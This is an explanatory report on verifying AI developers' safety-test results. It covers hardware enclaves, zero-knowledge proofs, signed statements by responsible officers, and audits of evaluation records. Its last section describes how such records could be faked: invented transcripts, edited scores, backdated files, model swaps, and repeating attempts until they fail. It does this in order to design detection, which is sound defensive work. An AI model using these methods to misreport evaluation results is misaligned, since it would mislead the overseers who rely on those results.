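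Usually one side reveals its secrets to the other and relies on a contract to protect them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly. A sealed-off computer that runs the test and signs the score could replace some of the trust this requires, as could a mathematical proof that the developer did the calculation correctly.

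### How secure hardware signs a score

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. In principle, even the machine's owner cannot read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine enclaves with hardware attestation in a protocol for AI tests. For checkpoint A it would work like this:

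1. The enclave starts from a published software image, and the chip measures that image and the firmware by hashing them.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a message containing the measurement and the new public key, using a secret key that should never leave the chip.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the measurement with the image they inspected beforehand. If it matches, they know that the public key belongs to an enclave running that software.
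4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them. The evaluator does the same with its tasks and testing code.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything it received. It then runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the testing code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one overall score.
6. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the tasks and the code, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

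The AI Office could then compare the model's hash with the one in the developer's manifest without seeing the weights or the tasks.

The protocol can also cover the model that people use. A second enclave answers users and signs each reply. It loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the published statement. If the developer tried to serve checkpoint B, the enclave would not load it, because nobody has run the test on B.

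In step 5, only the overall score leaves the enclave. The enclave has no permanent storage, so if 300 attempts crashed, nobody could find that out later. The testing code should therefore also export the full log, encrypted for the evaluator, and the signed statement should include the log's hash.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, that was compressed to 4 bits per weight, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

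The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave relative to a GPU, and using the enclave multiplies that by another 2.2. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from doing without a GPU, and the researchers expect that an enclave with one could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

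If the 1,200 attempts in the hacking test averaged 100,000 tokens each, one machine like the prototype would need about two years and $7,000, compared with a week and less than $150 for the GPU.

Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. They attribute the gap to lower precision and a difference in context size. Their protocol can sign a statement that a compressed copy came from a particular original, and they suggest that outsiders could then accept a test of the copy as a valid approximation of testing the original. That seems too lenient for a safety test, where a 7.5-point difference could easily change whether a model crosses a threshold.

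NVIDIA's H100 chip supports GPU enclaves but has 80 gigabytes of memory, so checkpoint A's 2 terabytes would need at least 25 chips. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this protection did not yet extend across several GPUs. That limit has probably eased. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing "private inference", in which users send encrypted prompts to an enclave, and OpenAI's large models presumably need more than one chip.

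### Pilots with developers and government institutes

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for working with data that users aren't allowed to see, has organised the main trials. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first, which involved staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). It used an H100 enclave and OpenMined's PySyft software. The trial tested the technical setup without using any secret material. The model was GPT-2, which has been public for years, and the questions came from a public biology dataset.

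In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used prompts of its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

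*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the method works on a commercial model. However, it presents the method mainly as a way to keep test questions from developers, rather than to convince a third party that a score is genuine. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so the company under test operated the machines.

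In the US, NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI is the part of NIST involved.

### When the developer owns the machine

All of this depends on the secret key inside the chip. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that extracted or forged attestation keys. Anyone with such a key could sign a statement that checkpoint A had scored 5% without running any of the tasks.

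Chip makers designed enclaves mostly for customers who rent computers in somebody else's data centre, where a physical attacker would first have to get into the building. A developer that tests its own model already has access to the building, can have the machine to itself for months, and may benefit from a low score. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so NVIDIA does not promise protection against a developer that carries one out.

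The parties could partly remedy this by putting the machine in a building that neither controls. They could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating the test this way makes the secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes guards, access controls and inspections a basic requirement and rules out relying on signing keys alone to protect against tampering.

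The evaluation log should also record the chip's model and firmware version. If researchers later break that chip's security, officials can find every test result that relied on it. A timestamp from before the attack became public would make a statement more credible, as it would with a stolen signing key, although somebody might have secretly known of the attack earlier.

Secrets can also leak outside the enclave. According to Miller, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. A reseller then cut off three providers, one of which apparently runs only enclave-based services. Three providers is a tiny sample, but an attestation covers only the software that the chip measured, and a prompt may pass through other software before it reaches the enclave.

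### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a file that lets a reader check that somebody did a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else about the secret numbers involved. It doesn't require a special chip.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. But language models spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking that. Suppose the developer multiplies two tables, *X* and *Y*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the result as *Z*. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a column *r* of 1,000 random numbers and test whether

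*X*(*Yr*) = *Zr*,

which takes only three million. If *Z* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

In that example the checker has to see the tables. Proof systems for language models use related shortcuts but keep the weights hidden:

1. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short piece of data that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on a prompt and commits to the intermediate numbers in the same way.
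3. A hash of these commitments determines which random checks the developer must answer, so it cannot pick easy ones.
4. The developer answers the checks, using random numbers to mask anything that would reveal the weights.
5. Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can verify the answers.

A *zkSNARK* is a short proof of this kind that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to test scores. It combines proofs of a model's outputs on a whole dataset into one statement that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. The test inputs are public.

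The evaluator's secrets are harder to protect this way. Whoever computes the proof needs both the weights and the questions, and only the developer has the weights, so a zero-knowledge proof can hide the questions from the public but not from the developer. The evaluator could wait until the developer has committed to the weights, send the questions, and never use them again. The developer then couldn't train checkpoint A on them, but the evaluator would need 400 new tasks for the next model. Computing the proof inside an enclave would keep the questions secret, but the evaluator would again have to trust the chip.

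### Proving times for language models

Proofs used to be far too slow for this. According to *DiFR*, zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. Some tools are still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the largest GPT-2 model tested, a tiny model by current standards, took an average of 526 seconds on ordinary processors.

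GPU-based systems improved greatly during 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with outside researchers, mostly from universities. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models of around 30 billion weights. The start-up Attestable has published early figures for a third system, which noze reports.

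| System | Model | Speed on one GPU | Longest text | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens per second | 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 tokens per second for a 4,096-token text | 16,384 tokens | No |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | About 16,000 tokens | Yes |

The work of proving a test result depends mainly on how many weights the model uses for each token and, for long texts, on their length. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't tell how far proof systems are from handling the largest ones.

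Proving the results of a short written test is now practical. Suppose the evaluator asks 400 biology questions three times each, and each question with its answer takes 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove all 1,200 answers in about three hours. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. The whole set would therefore total about 23 gigabytes and take under six hours to check. Preparing the commitment takes another 39 minutes, once per model.

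None of the three systems can yet prove a result from the hacking test, because a transcript of 100,000 tokens is far too long for them.

They also differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. That suits a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but not a model that reasons for several paragraphs first. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. That is about 16 tests of 1,200 answers each, and a cautious developer with secret weights would not use Sable at all.

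Generating a proof still takes much more computing than running the model. For FlashProve, Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. A company could afford that for one test but not for all its traffic. If it sent its public replies first and then proved one in every 1,000, chosen at random, its computing bill would rise by about 7%.

### The model inside the proof

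These three systems prove results about a converted version of checkpoint A that uses only whole numbers, not about the model exactly as the developer runs it. The prover converts the model because rounding makes the output of ordinary model software too variable to prove exactly. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that the converted version "is not what runs" when customers use the service.

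Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-ranked token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores changed less, with Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scoring within 1.7 points of the originals on a school mathematics test and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

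A proven score of 20% would therefore belong to the whole-number copy of checkpoint A. The developer could run a bridging test between the copy and the original, or serve the copy to the public. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B generated text about as fast as a standard compressed version with a single request, and at 79% of its speed with 32 at once. Serving the copy is therefore realistic if the developer accepts some loss of quality.

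Other designs avoid the stand-in or reduce the computation needed by checking less. Song proposes proving random samples of the original calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song argues that most realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would make much more than half of it wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-weight model. However, each of the protocol's proofs includes some of the model's weights, so the protocol suits open models better than secret ones.

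The proof software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound. The program that generates the proofs has no such guarantee, and according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that its paper, Lean version and running code match.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of the model's calculation covers only what the model did with the text it received. In a hacking test, much of that text comes from the practice server. A developer could send false error messages to checkpoint A so that every attack appeared to fail, and the proof would still be valid. Enclaves have an advantage here because the practice server and the grading program could run inside one along with the model.

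Neither method can show that the tasks or the elicitation were good, and secrecy may make elicitation worse. In a double-blind test, the evaluator has to write code for a model it cannot inspect, and the developer's engineers cannot read the transcripts to see what broke. OpenMined says one of the practical problems it had to solve was writing software to run on another organisation's hidden files. The two sides should probably rehearse with practice tasks on an open model before the real run.

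Signing a score also doesn't prevent unreported runs, although the enclave's software could help by requiring a number from the run register before it starts.

A regulator with the power to enter the developer's premises may find it simpler to send an inspector to check the hash of the weights and watch the test. An enclave is worth the trouble mainly when the developer must never see the evaluator's questions, as with a government institute's classified biology test. A proof makes more sense when many people need to check the same result and do not trust the inspector or each other.

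## Signed statements by responsible officers

A chip or a mathematical proof can confirm that checkpoint A gave certain answers, but not that the hypothetical developer ran no other hacking tests that month, or that it excluded run 143 because a tool had broken. Only people inside the company know these things, so an official who needs them on record has to get one of those people to sign a statement about them.

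A signature strengthens a record if it comes from a named person whom investigators can question, supports a specific claim that could be false, and exposes someone to a penalty if the claim is false. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence meets only the first condition. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page document includes a page of signatures from leaders of six companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai. But they signed promises about future controls and audits, not claims about tests they had already run. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

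### Choices in designing a statement

The head of testing usually knows the most about a test but may not have the power to delay a release. That power lies with the chief executive, who may never have opened an evaluation log. Requiring both to sign solves this with little extra work and stops either from claiming that the other was responsible.

The statement can cover facts, compliance or belief. "Checkpoint A scored 20.0% in run 142" is a statement of fact, which anyone with the log can check. "We followed our safety framework" is a claim of compliance, and it is only as demanding as the framework, which the developer wrote. "I believe the model is safe to release" is a statement of belief, the hardest kind to disprove. Even so, the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share offering, that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important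 facts about its basis.

Lawmakers also have to decide how much the signer must know. Suppose an officer signs a statement that the hacking test had three full runs when it had ten. Under a strict rule, the officer is liable even without knowing the statement was false. If the law requires a reasonable inquiry, the officer is liable for failing to ask. If it punishes only knowing falsehoods, a prosecutor has to prove that the officer knew about the other seven runs. A strict rule might scare off careful people, while punishing only knowing falsehoods rewards officers who avoid asking questions. For AI tests, a duty to inquire is probably best, because most of the benefit comes from making a senior person ask questions.

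The officer should keep a dated list of the logs consulted, the questions asked and the answers. Without it, nobody can tell later whether the officer's inquiry was reasonable.

### What AI laws and bills require

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The statement would have had to describe how the signer had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and any outsiders the developer had relied on. Earlier drafts put the signer under penalty of perjury, but legislators replaced that with civil penalties in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

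California, New York and Illinois now rely on bans on false statements. The Illinois act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The act exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

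That exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable. An officer who honestly repeated the 20% figure without asking about other runs acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. A company with a run register and a list of the officer's questions could defend itself much more easily than one with neither, so the exception gives developers some reason to keep good records. The act does not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable.

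The company pays the penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer at the $500 million revenue minimum to count as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers, but the section on penalties doesn't.

California's version has the same good-faith exception. Legislators added it during drafting and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's ban is similar, although Davis Wright Tremaine does not mention a good-faith exception in its summary.

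None of these three laws requires an officer to sign a safety report. The only signature Illinois requires on the results of safety work is that of the outside lead auditor who certifies the results of the annual audit. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies something false.

The European code is more specific about who is responsible for what. Measure 8.1 divides the work into overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how the company manages it, and giving assurance that the system works. A company that follows the code's example arrangement gives the monitoring job to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products. That person would be a good signatory, but the code does not require anyone to sign. It treats a Model Report as "confirmed" once the report has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Under the AI Act,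 the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, but an investigator would still have to find out who approved the answers.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in its transparency report. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little because a knowing falsehood can hardly be in good faith. A developer that carelessly misreported its runs could be liable in Illinois but probably not under this bill.

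The bill requires more from outsiders. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Its lead partner would certify four things:

- The report is accurate and omits nothing material.
- The organisation was qualified to do the work.
- It had no conflicts of interest.
- The assessment followed the regulations.

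This is much better than Illinois's bare "certifying the results of the audit", because each of the four points could be false. An organisation that failed in its duties would lose its licence. But the section on developers' own reports does not require any of their officers to sign.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. One of them, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals and describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system. A licence application would be a natural place for an officer's statement. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a government agency about something material, with or without a signature, so signing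 the application would mainly make it easier to prove who made the claim.

The companies in the White House Accord could adopt officer statements without waiting for Congress. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. A signed account of the tests would give that committee a specific record to review.

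### Certification in finance and cybersecurity

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and report whether those controls work. Finally, they confirm that they have told the auditors about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

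Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies (23 NYCRR 500.17) gives an honest officer something truthful to file when the company has not complied. By April 15 each year, a company must either certify that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year or file an acknowledgement that it did not. The acknowledgement must list the sections the company failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign, and the company must hold documents that support what they signed.

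The state's Department of Financial Services enforces the rule. In 2021 National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million in a case that included a false certificate. The company paid, rather than the person who signed the certificate. It had certified compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

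The same department will house the office that oversees New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine think the department may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity. An annual certificate for AI testing would fit the department's existing practice, though developers might argue that the act does not authorise one.

| Regime | Who signs | What they certify | Penalty for a false certificate |
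|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | No material falsehood that they know of; state of internal controls | Civil action by the SEC, including against the officers |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The same two officers | The report follows the rules and fairly presents the company's finances | Prison and fines for the officers |
| New York cybersecurity rule | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | Material compliance, or a list of failures | Usually a fine on the company |
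| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or above | Compliance, and how the signer checked it | Civil penalties on the developer |
| Illinois AI act | Lead auditor | Results of the audit | None specified |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Lead partner of the verifier | Accuracy, qualifications, independence and method | Loss of the verifier's licence |

### Collecting confirmations from staff

A chief executive cannot personally check a large company's accounts, so many companies ask managers to sign confirmations of their own first. Accountants call this sub-certification. For the hacking test it could work as follows:

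1. The engineer who loaded checkpoint A confirms that its hash matched the manifest.
2. The head of testing confirms that the run register lists every run and that the reasons for exclusions are true.
3. The manager of the computing clusters confirms that the bills match the register.
4. The engineer responsible for the release confirms which weights the servers will load.
5. The officer reads the four confirmations, asks about anything odd and signs the final statement.

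Each form should have a space for exceptions, so that problems people might otherwise only mention in conversation reach the officer in writing. If the head of testing writes "except for two runs in January, before the register opened", the officer can no longer honestly sign that there were no other runs.

This sort of news does not always reach senior officers or get a response. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models for months before the Hugging Face incident. A confirmation form would have made the warnings harder to overlook, though it would not have forced anyone to act. Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers or violations anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A report is not shared with any officer or director it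 accuses. An officer who had received such a report would struggle to claim ignorance afterwards.

Sub-certification can also leave nobody accountable. If the officer relies on the head of testing, who relies on an engineer who signed "to the best of my knowledge", nobody has really vouched for the statement. Staff should therefore sign only for what they did or checked themselves.

### Whether signing changes conduct

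The start of Sarbanes-Oxley created a natural experiment. In June 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by August 14. If the oaths gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when companies filed them or failed to. Researchers look for such moves with an event study, which compares a share's return around a date with the return expected from the wider market's movement.

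*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) concluded that it was not. Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares gained when their chief executives certified. Certification may have been more informative for banks because outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans. An AI developer's private tests are even harder for outsiders to assess, so the bank result may be the better guide, but it comes from only 42 companies during a single summer.

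Share prices reflect what investors believed, so they cannot establish whether executives became more honest. Lobo and Zhou (2006) compared company accounts before and after the new rules and found that managers became more cautious, recognising losses more quickly than gains. But Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied data from 1987 to 2005 and found that, after the act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better and more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. Neither study can isolate the effect of the signatures, because Congress created a new regulator for auditors and tightened several other rules at the same time.

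A well-known set of experiments by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) seemed to show that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in. In one laboratory study, 37% of participants who signed at the top overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field study of 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, which could raise their premiums.

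In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues reported that signing first made no difference in five similar experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of one laboratory study with 1,235. They also posted the original insurance data, and in 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that the data were fabricated. The recorded mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, which real drivers' mileages would not do. The journal retracted the paper that year. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory studies. The two researchers responsible for the disputed data sets have denied fabricating them.

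Better evidence now exists on how the wording of a promise affects honesty. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the US play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting taxable income. Of the 21 honesty oaths tested against no oath, ten raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points and the rest had no clear effect. The stakes were small and nobody risked prison, so the results are weak evidence of how a chief executive would act with a product launch at stake, but they do suggest that the wording of a signed statement deserves some care.

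There is no good evidence that signing a statement makes executives more honest. The case for officer statements depends more on the penalty for a false one, and on the questions a sensible officer asks before accepting that risk.

### Two statements about checkpoints A and B

Suppose the invented developer plans to release checkpoint B on March 15, 2027. Its chief executive could sign this:

> To the best of my knowledge, the company has tested its model rigorously, in line with industry best practice, and believes the model's risks are acceptable.

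The chief risk officer and the head of testing could instead sign this:

> From February 8 to 10, we completed three full runs of our 400-task hacking test on checkpoint A (weights hash 52d0e7ab...), with filters off. The scores were 20.0%, 15.8% and 22.0%. We excluded the second because a tool broke on 90 tasks. We made no other full run of this test on checkpoint A. The model we will release on March 15 is checkpoint B (weights hash c7419f06...), not checkpoint A. On March 10, checkpoint B solved 96 of the same 400 tasks, with one attempt at each and filters off, compared with 80 for checkpoint A in its first run. This increase of 4 percentage points exceeds the 2-point limit in our safety framework, and we have not completed the full assessment that the framework then requires. Before signing, we read the logs of all these runs, compared the run register with the computing bills and questioned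 the engineers who ran the tests. We know of nothing that makes this statement misleading.

The first statement would be almost impossible to prove false. "Rigorously", "best practice" and "acceptable" have no agreed meaning, and "its model" could refer to A, B or both. The chief executive could sign it even if the developer had run the test ten times and kept the lowest score, or if nobody had tested checkpoint B at all. American courts often dismiss claims based on such language because they consider it "puffery", praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

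If almost any sentence in the second statement were false, a particular record would show it. A fourth run in the computing bills would contradict point 1. A different hash on the servers would contradict point 2, and the transcripts from March 10 would show whether point 3 is true.

Point 4 matters most. The chief executive could sign the first statement without learning that the developer was about to break its own framework, but nobody could truthfully complete the second without revealing it. The officers would probably refuse to sign and ask for a delay. The main benefit of a specific form may be that it can change the decision before anyone has to enforce a penalty.

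Lawyers will try to keep their companies from writing such statements voluntarily, so a regulator should prescribe the form, including the hashes, the number of runs and an explicit list of exclusions.

### Paperwork and scapegoats

People who may be punished for what they sign collect documents to protect themselves. Some of these documents are useless, such as long legal memos explaining why the officer was entitled to rely on someone else. But for AI tests, the best protection would be the run register, the transcripts and the comparison with the computing bills, all of which an auditor would want anyway.

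It would be more worrying if officers avoided producing awkward results. Cohen and colleagues found that companies shifted from one kind of manipulation to another, and officers might do something similar. An officer who must certify every test result has a reason to run fewer tests, or to choose ones the model will probably fail. The form should therefore also list any test that the framework called for but the developer did not run.

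Certification can also put the blame on the wrong person. At HealthSouth, an American hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, several former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, including Weston Smith, who admitted certifying a false report under Sarbanes-Oxley. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said he had not known about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The verdict may have been right on the evidence, but it shows how a rule based on knowledge can favour the most senior executive.

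A developer could give the job of signing to a head of testing who has no power to stop a release. Requiring a second signature from someone with that power would help, as would letting either signer attach a written disagreement. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. That would probably protect a head of testing who reported pressure to sign a false statement.

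Fining the company rather than the officer reduces the risk of scapegoating but gives the officer less reason to be careful. A fair compromise would be to fine the company for careless errors and reserve personal penalties for officers who knew a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. Officers should also be free to decline to sign. A refusal would be a useful warning if the developer had to tell the regulator who had declined and why, much as New York makes financial companies admit when they cannot certify.

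## Auditing the file and detecting fabricated records

Suppose an auditor visits the invented developer in April 2028, fourteen months after the hacking test, and receives a folder with the manifest, the run register, the logs and the officers' signed statement. The documents all agree with one another, but they would agree whether the developer had kept good records or somebody had made up the whole folder the week before.

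### The audit in order

The auditor could work through the folder in eight steps.

1. Obtain the records. The manifest, the register and the logs come from the developer. The lodged hashes should come straight from the regulator or whoever else has held them since 2027, because a developer that had faked the folder could supply hashes to match.
2. Recompute the hashes. The auditor hashes all 1,200 transcripts of run 142, rebuilds the hash tree and compares the result with the lodged root, then checks the preserved weights against the manifest. The auditor should bring its own hashing software, since a doctored program could simply print the expected answer.
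3. Reconcile the runs. Gaps in the register or unexplained computing time may point to omitted runs. The auditor also asks outside evaluators for their own copies of any results. If a government institute's hacking tests gave checkpoint A 35%, somebody needs to explain the developer's 20%.
4. Draw a random sample of transcripts.
5. Re-score them. If the grader is a program that looks for a hidden string, the auditor can quickly re-score all 1,200 attempts. Written answers about biology need experts, who will have time only for the sample.
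6. Re-run part of the test on the preserved weights.
7. Interview staff separately, including people who have since left. The auditor should ask the engineers what went wrong on February 9 before showing them the register's entry for run 143.
8. Write up the findings, along with everything the auditor could not check. If the developer has deleted checkpoint A, the report should state that nobody could do step 6.

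Financial auditors have learned from past failures to get evidence directly from outsiders. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. For years its auditors had relied partly on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank. An auditor of an AI developer can likewise write to the cloud company if the developer rents its chips. If the developer owns them, the best substitute is probably the log of the software that assigns jobs to chips, preferably obtained from a team not involved in testing.

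Step 6 can take several forms, and the most obvious is to run some of the tasks again. Two runs of the same model rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to compare scores. If the auditor reruns 200 tasks once each and a fifth of the results differ from the record, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about 6 points. The auditor would probably notice if checkpoint A were really 10 points better than its recorded score, but not if it were 3 points better.

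Recalculating the recorded replies with the preserved weights, as in the *DiFR* method, is more sensitive because a single hacking transcript contains far more text than the method needs. The method works best if the log includes the random seeds.

The auditor can also replay the model's commands on the practice server. If a transcript shows a password failing but the same password now works, either the server has changed or somebody has tampered with the transcript.

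### How someone could fake the record

| Form of fabrication | Step most likely to expose it | Version that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Invented transcripts | Recalculating replies and replaying commands | Genuine attempts that someone kept because they failed |
| Edited scores | Recomputing hashes, if the edit came after sealing; re-scoring, if it came before | An edit before sealing that also rewrites the end of the transcript, if the sample misses it |
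| Backdated files | Comparing dates with outside receipts for the lodged hashes | A note that nobody ever lodged, backed by staff who agree on a story |
| A weaker model tested under the stronger one's name | Recalculating replies with the stronger model's weights | A swap made everywhere, including in the manifest and the preserved weights |

Inventing transcripts used to take a lot of work. A person making up 1,200 hacking attempts would soon copy old ones or repeat phrases, and a patient reader might notice. Language models remove most of that labour. At the GPU prices in Schnabl and colleagues' trial, a small model could produce all 1,200 for less than $150, each with its own dead ends, typing mistakes and error messages.

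Auditors should therefore give little weight to whether a transcript looks real. Evidence that is hard to forge is more useful, such as a hash filed on the day of the test or text that matches checkpoint A's token probabilities. The simplest way to produce 1,200 transcripts that pass recalculation is to run checkpoint A on the tasks, as the developer was supposed to do.

A cleverer forger would build the false record from real transcripts. In the version of the example where the model has a one-in-three chance of success on 240 tasks, the developer has to turn 25 successes into failures to get below the 18% threshold for extra safeguards. It could repeat those 25 attempts until each one failed and keep only the failures, which would take about 38 extra attempts on average. Every transcript would be real and every score correct. The extra attempts would add about 3% to the run's computing,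 too little to stand out in a bill.

The best defence is to fix the random seeds in the test plan, for instance by calculating each from the run, task and attempt numbers. A repeated attempt would then either use the same seed or fail the auditor's recalculation. A forger could still repeat an attempt with the right seed and hope that small differences in timing or on the server made it fail. Lodging a hash of each transcript as soon as the attempt ends would leave less time for such repeats.

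An auditor can easily catch a developer passing off a weaker model as checkpoint A if the developer preserved the real one. This is much harder if the developer labelled the weaker model "checkpoint A" from the beginning, because every hash then matches. The auditor would need to check the file against other evidence, such as the training records, answers that an outside evaluator saved at the time, or checkpoint B. B's weights should be fairly close to A's after five weeks of further training, so the developer would need to explain a large difference.

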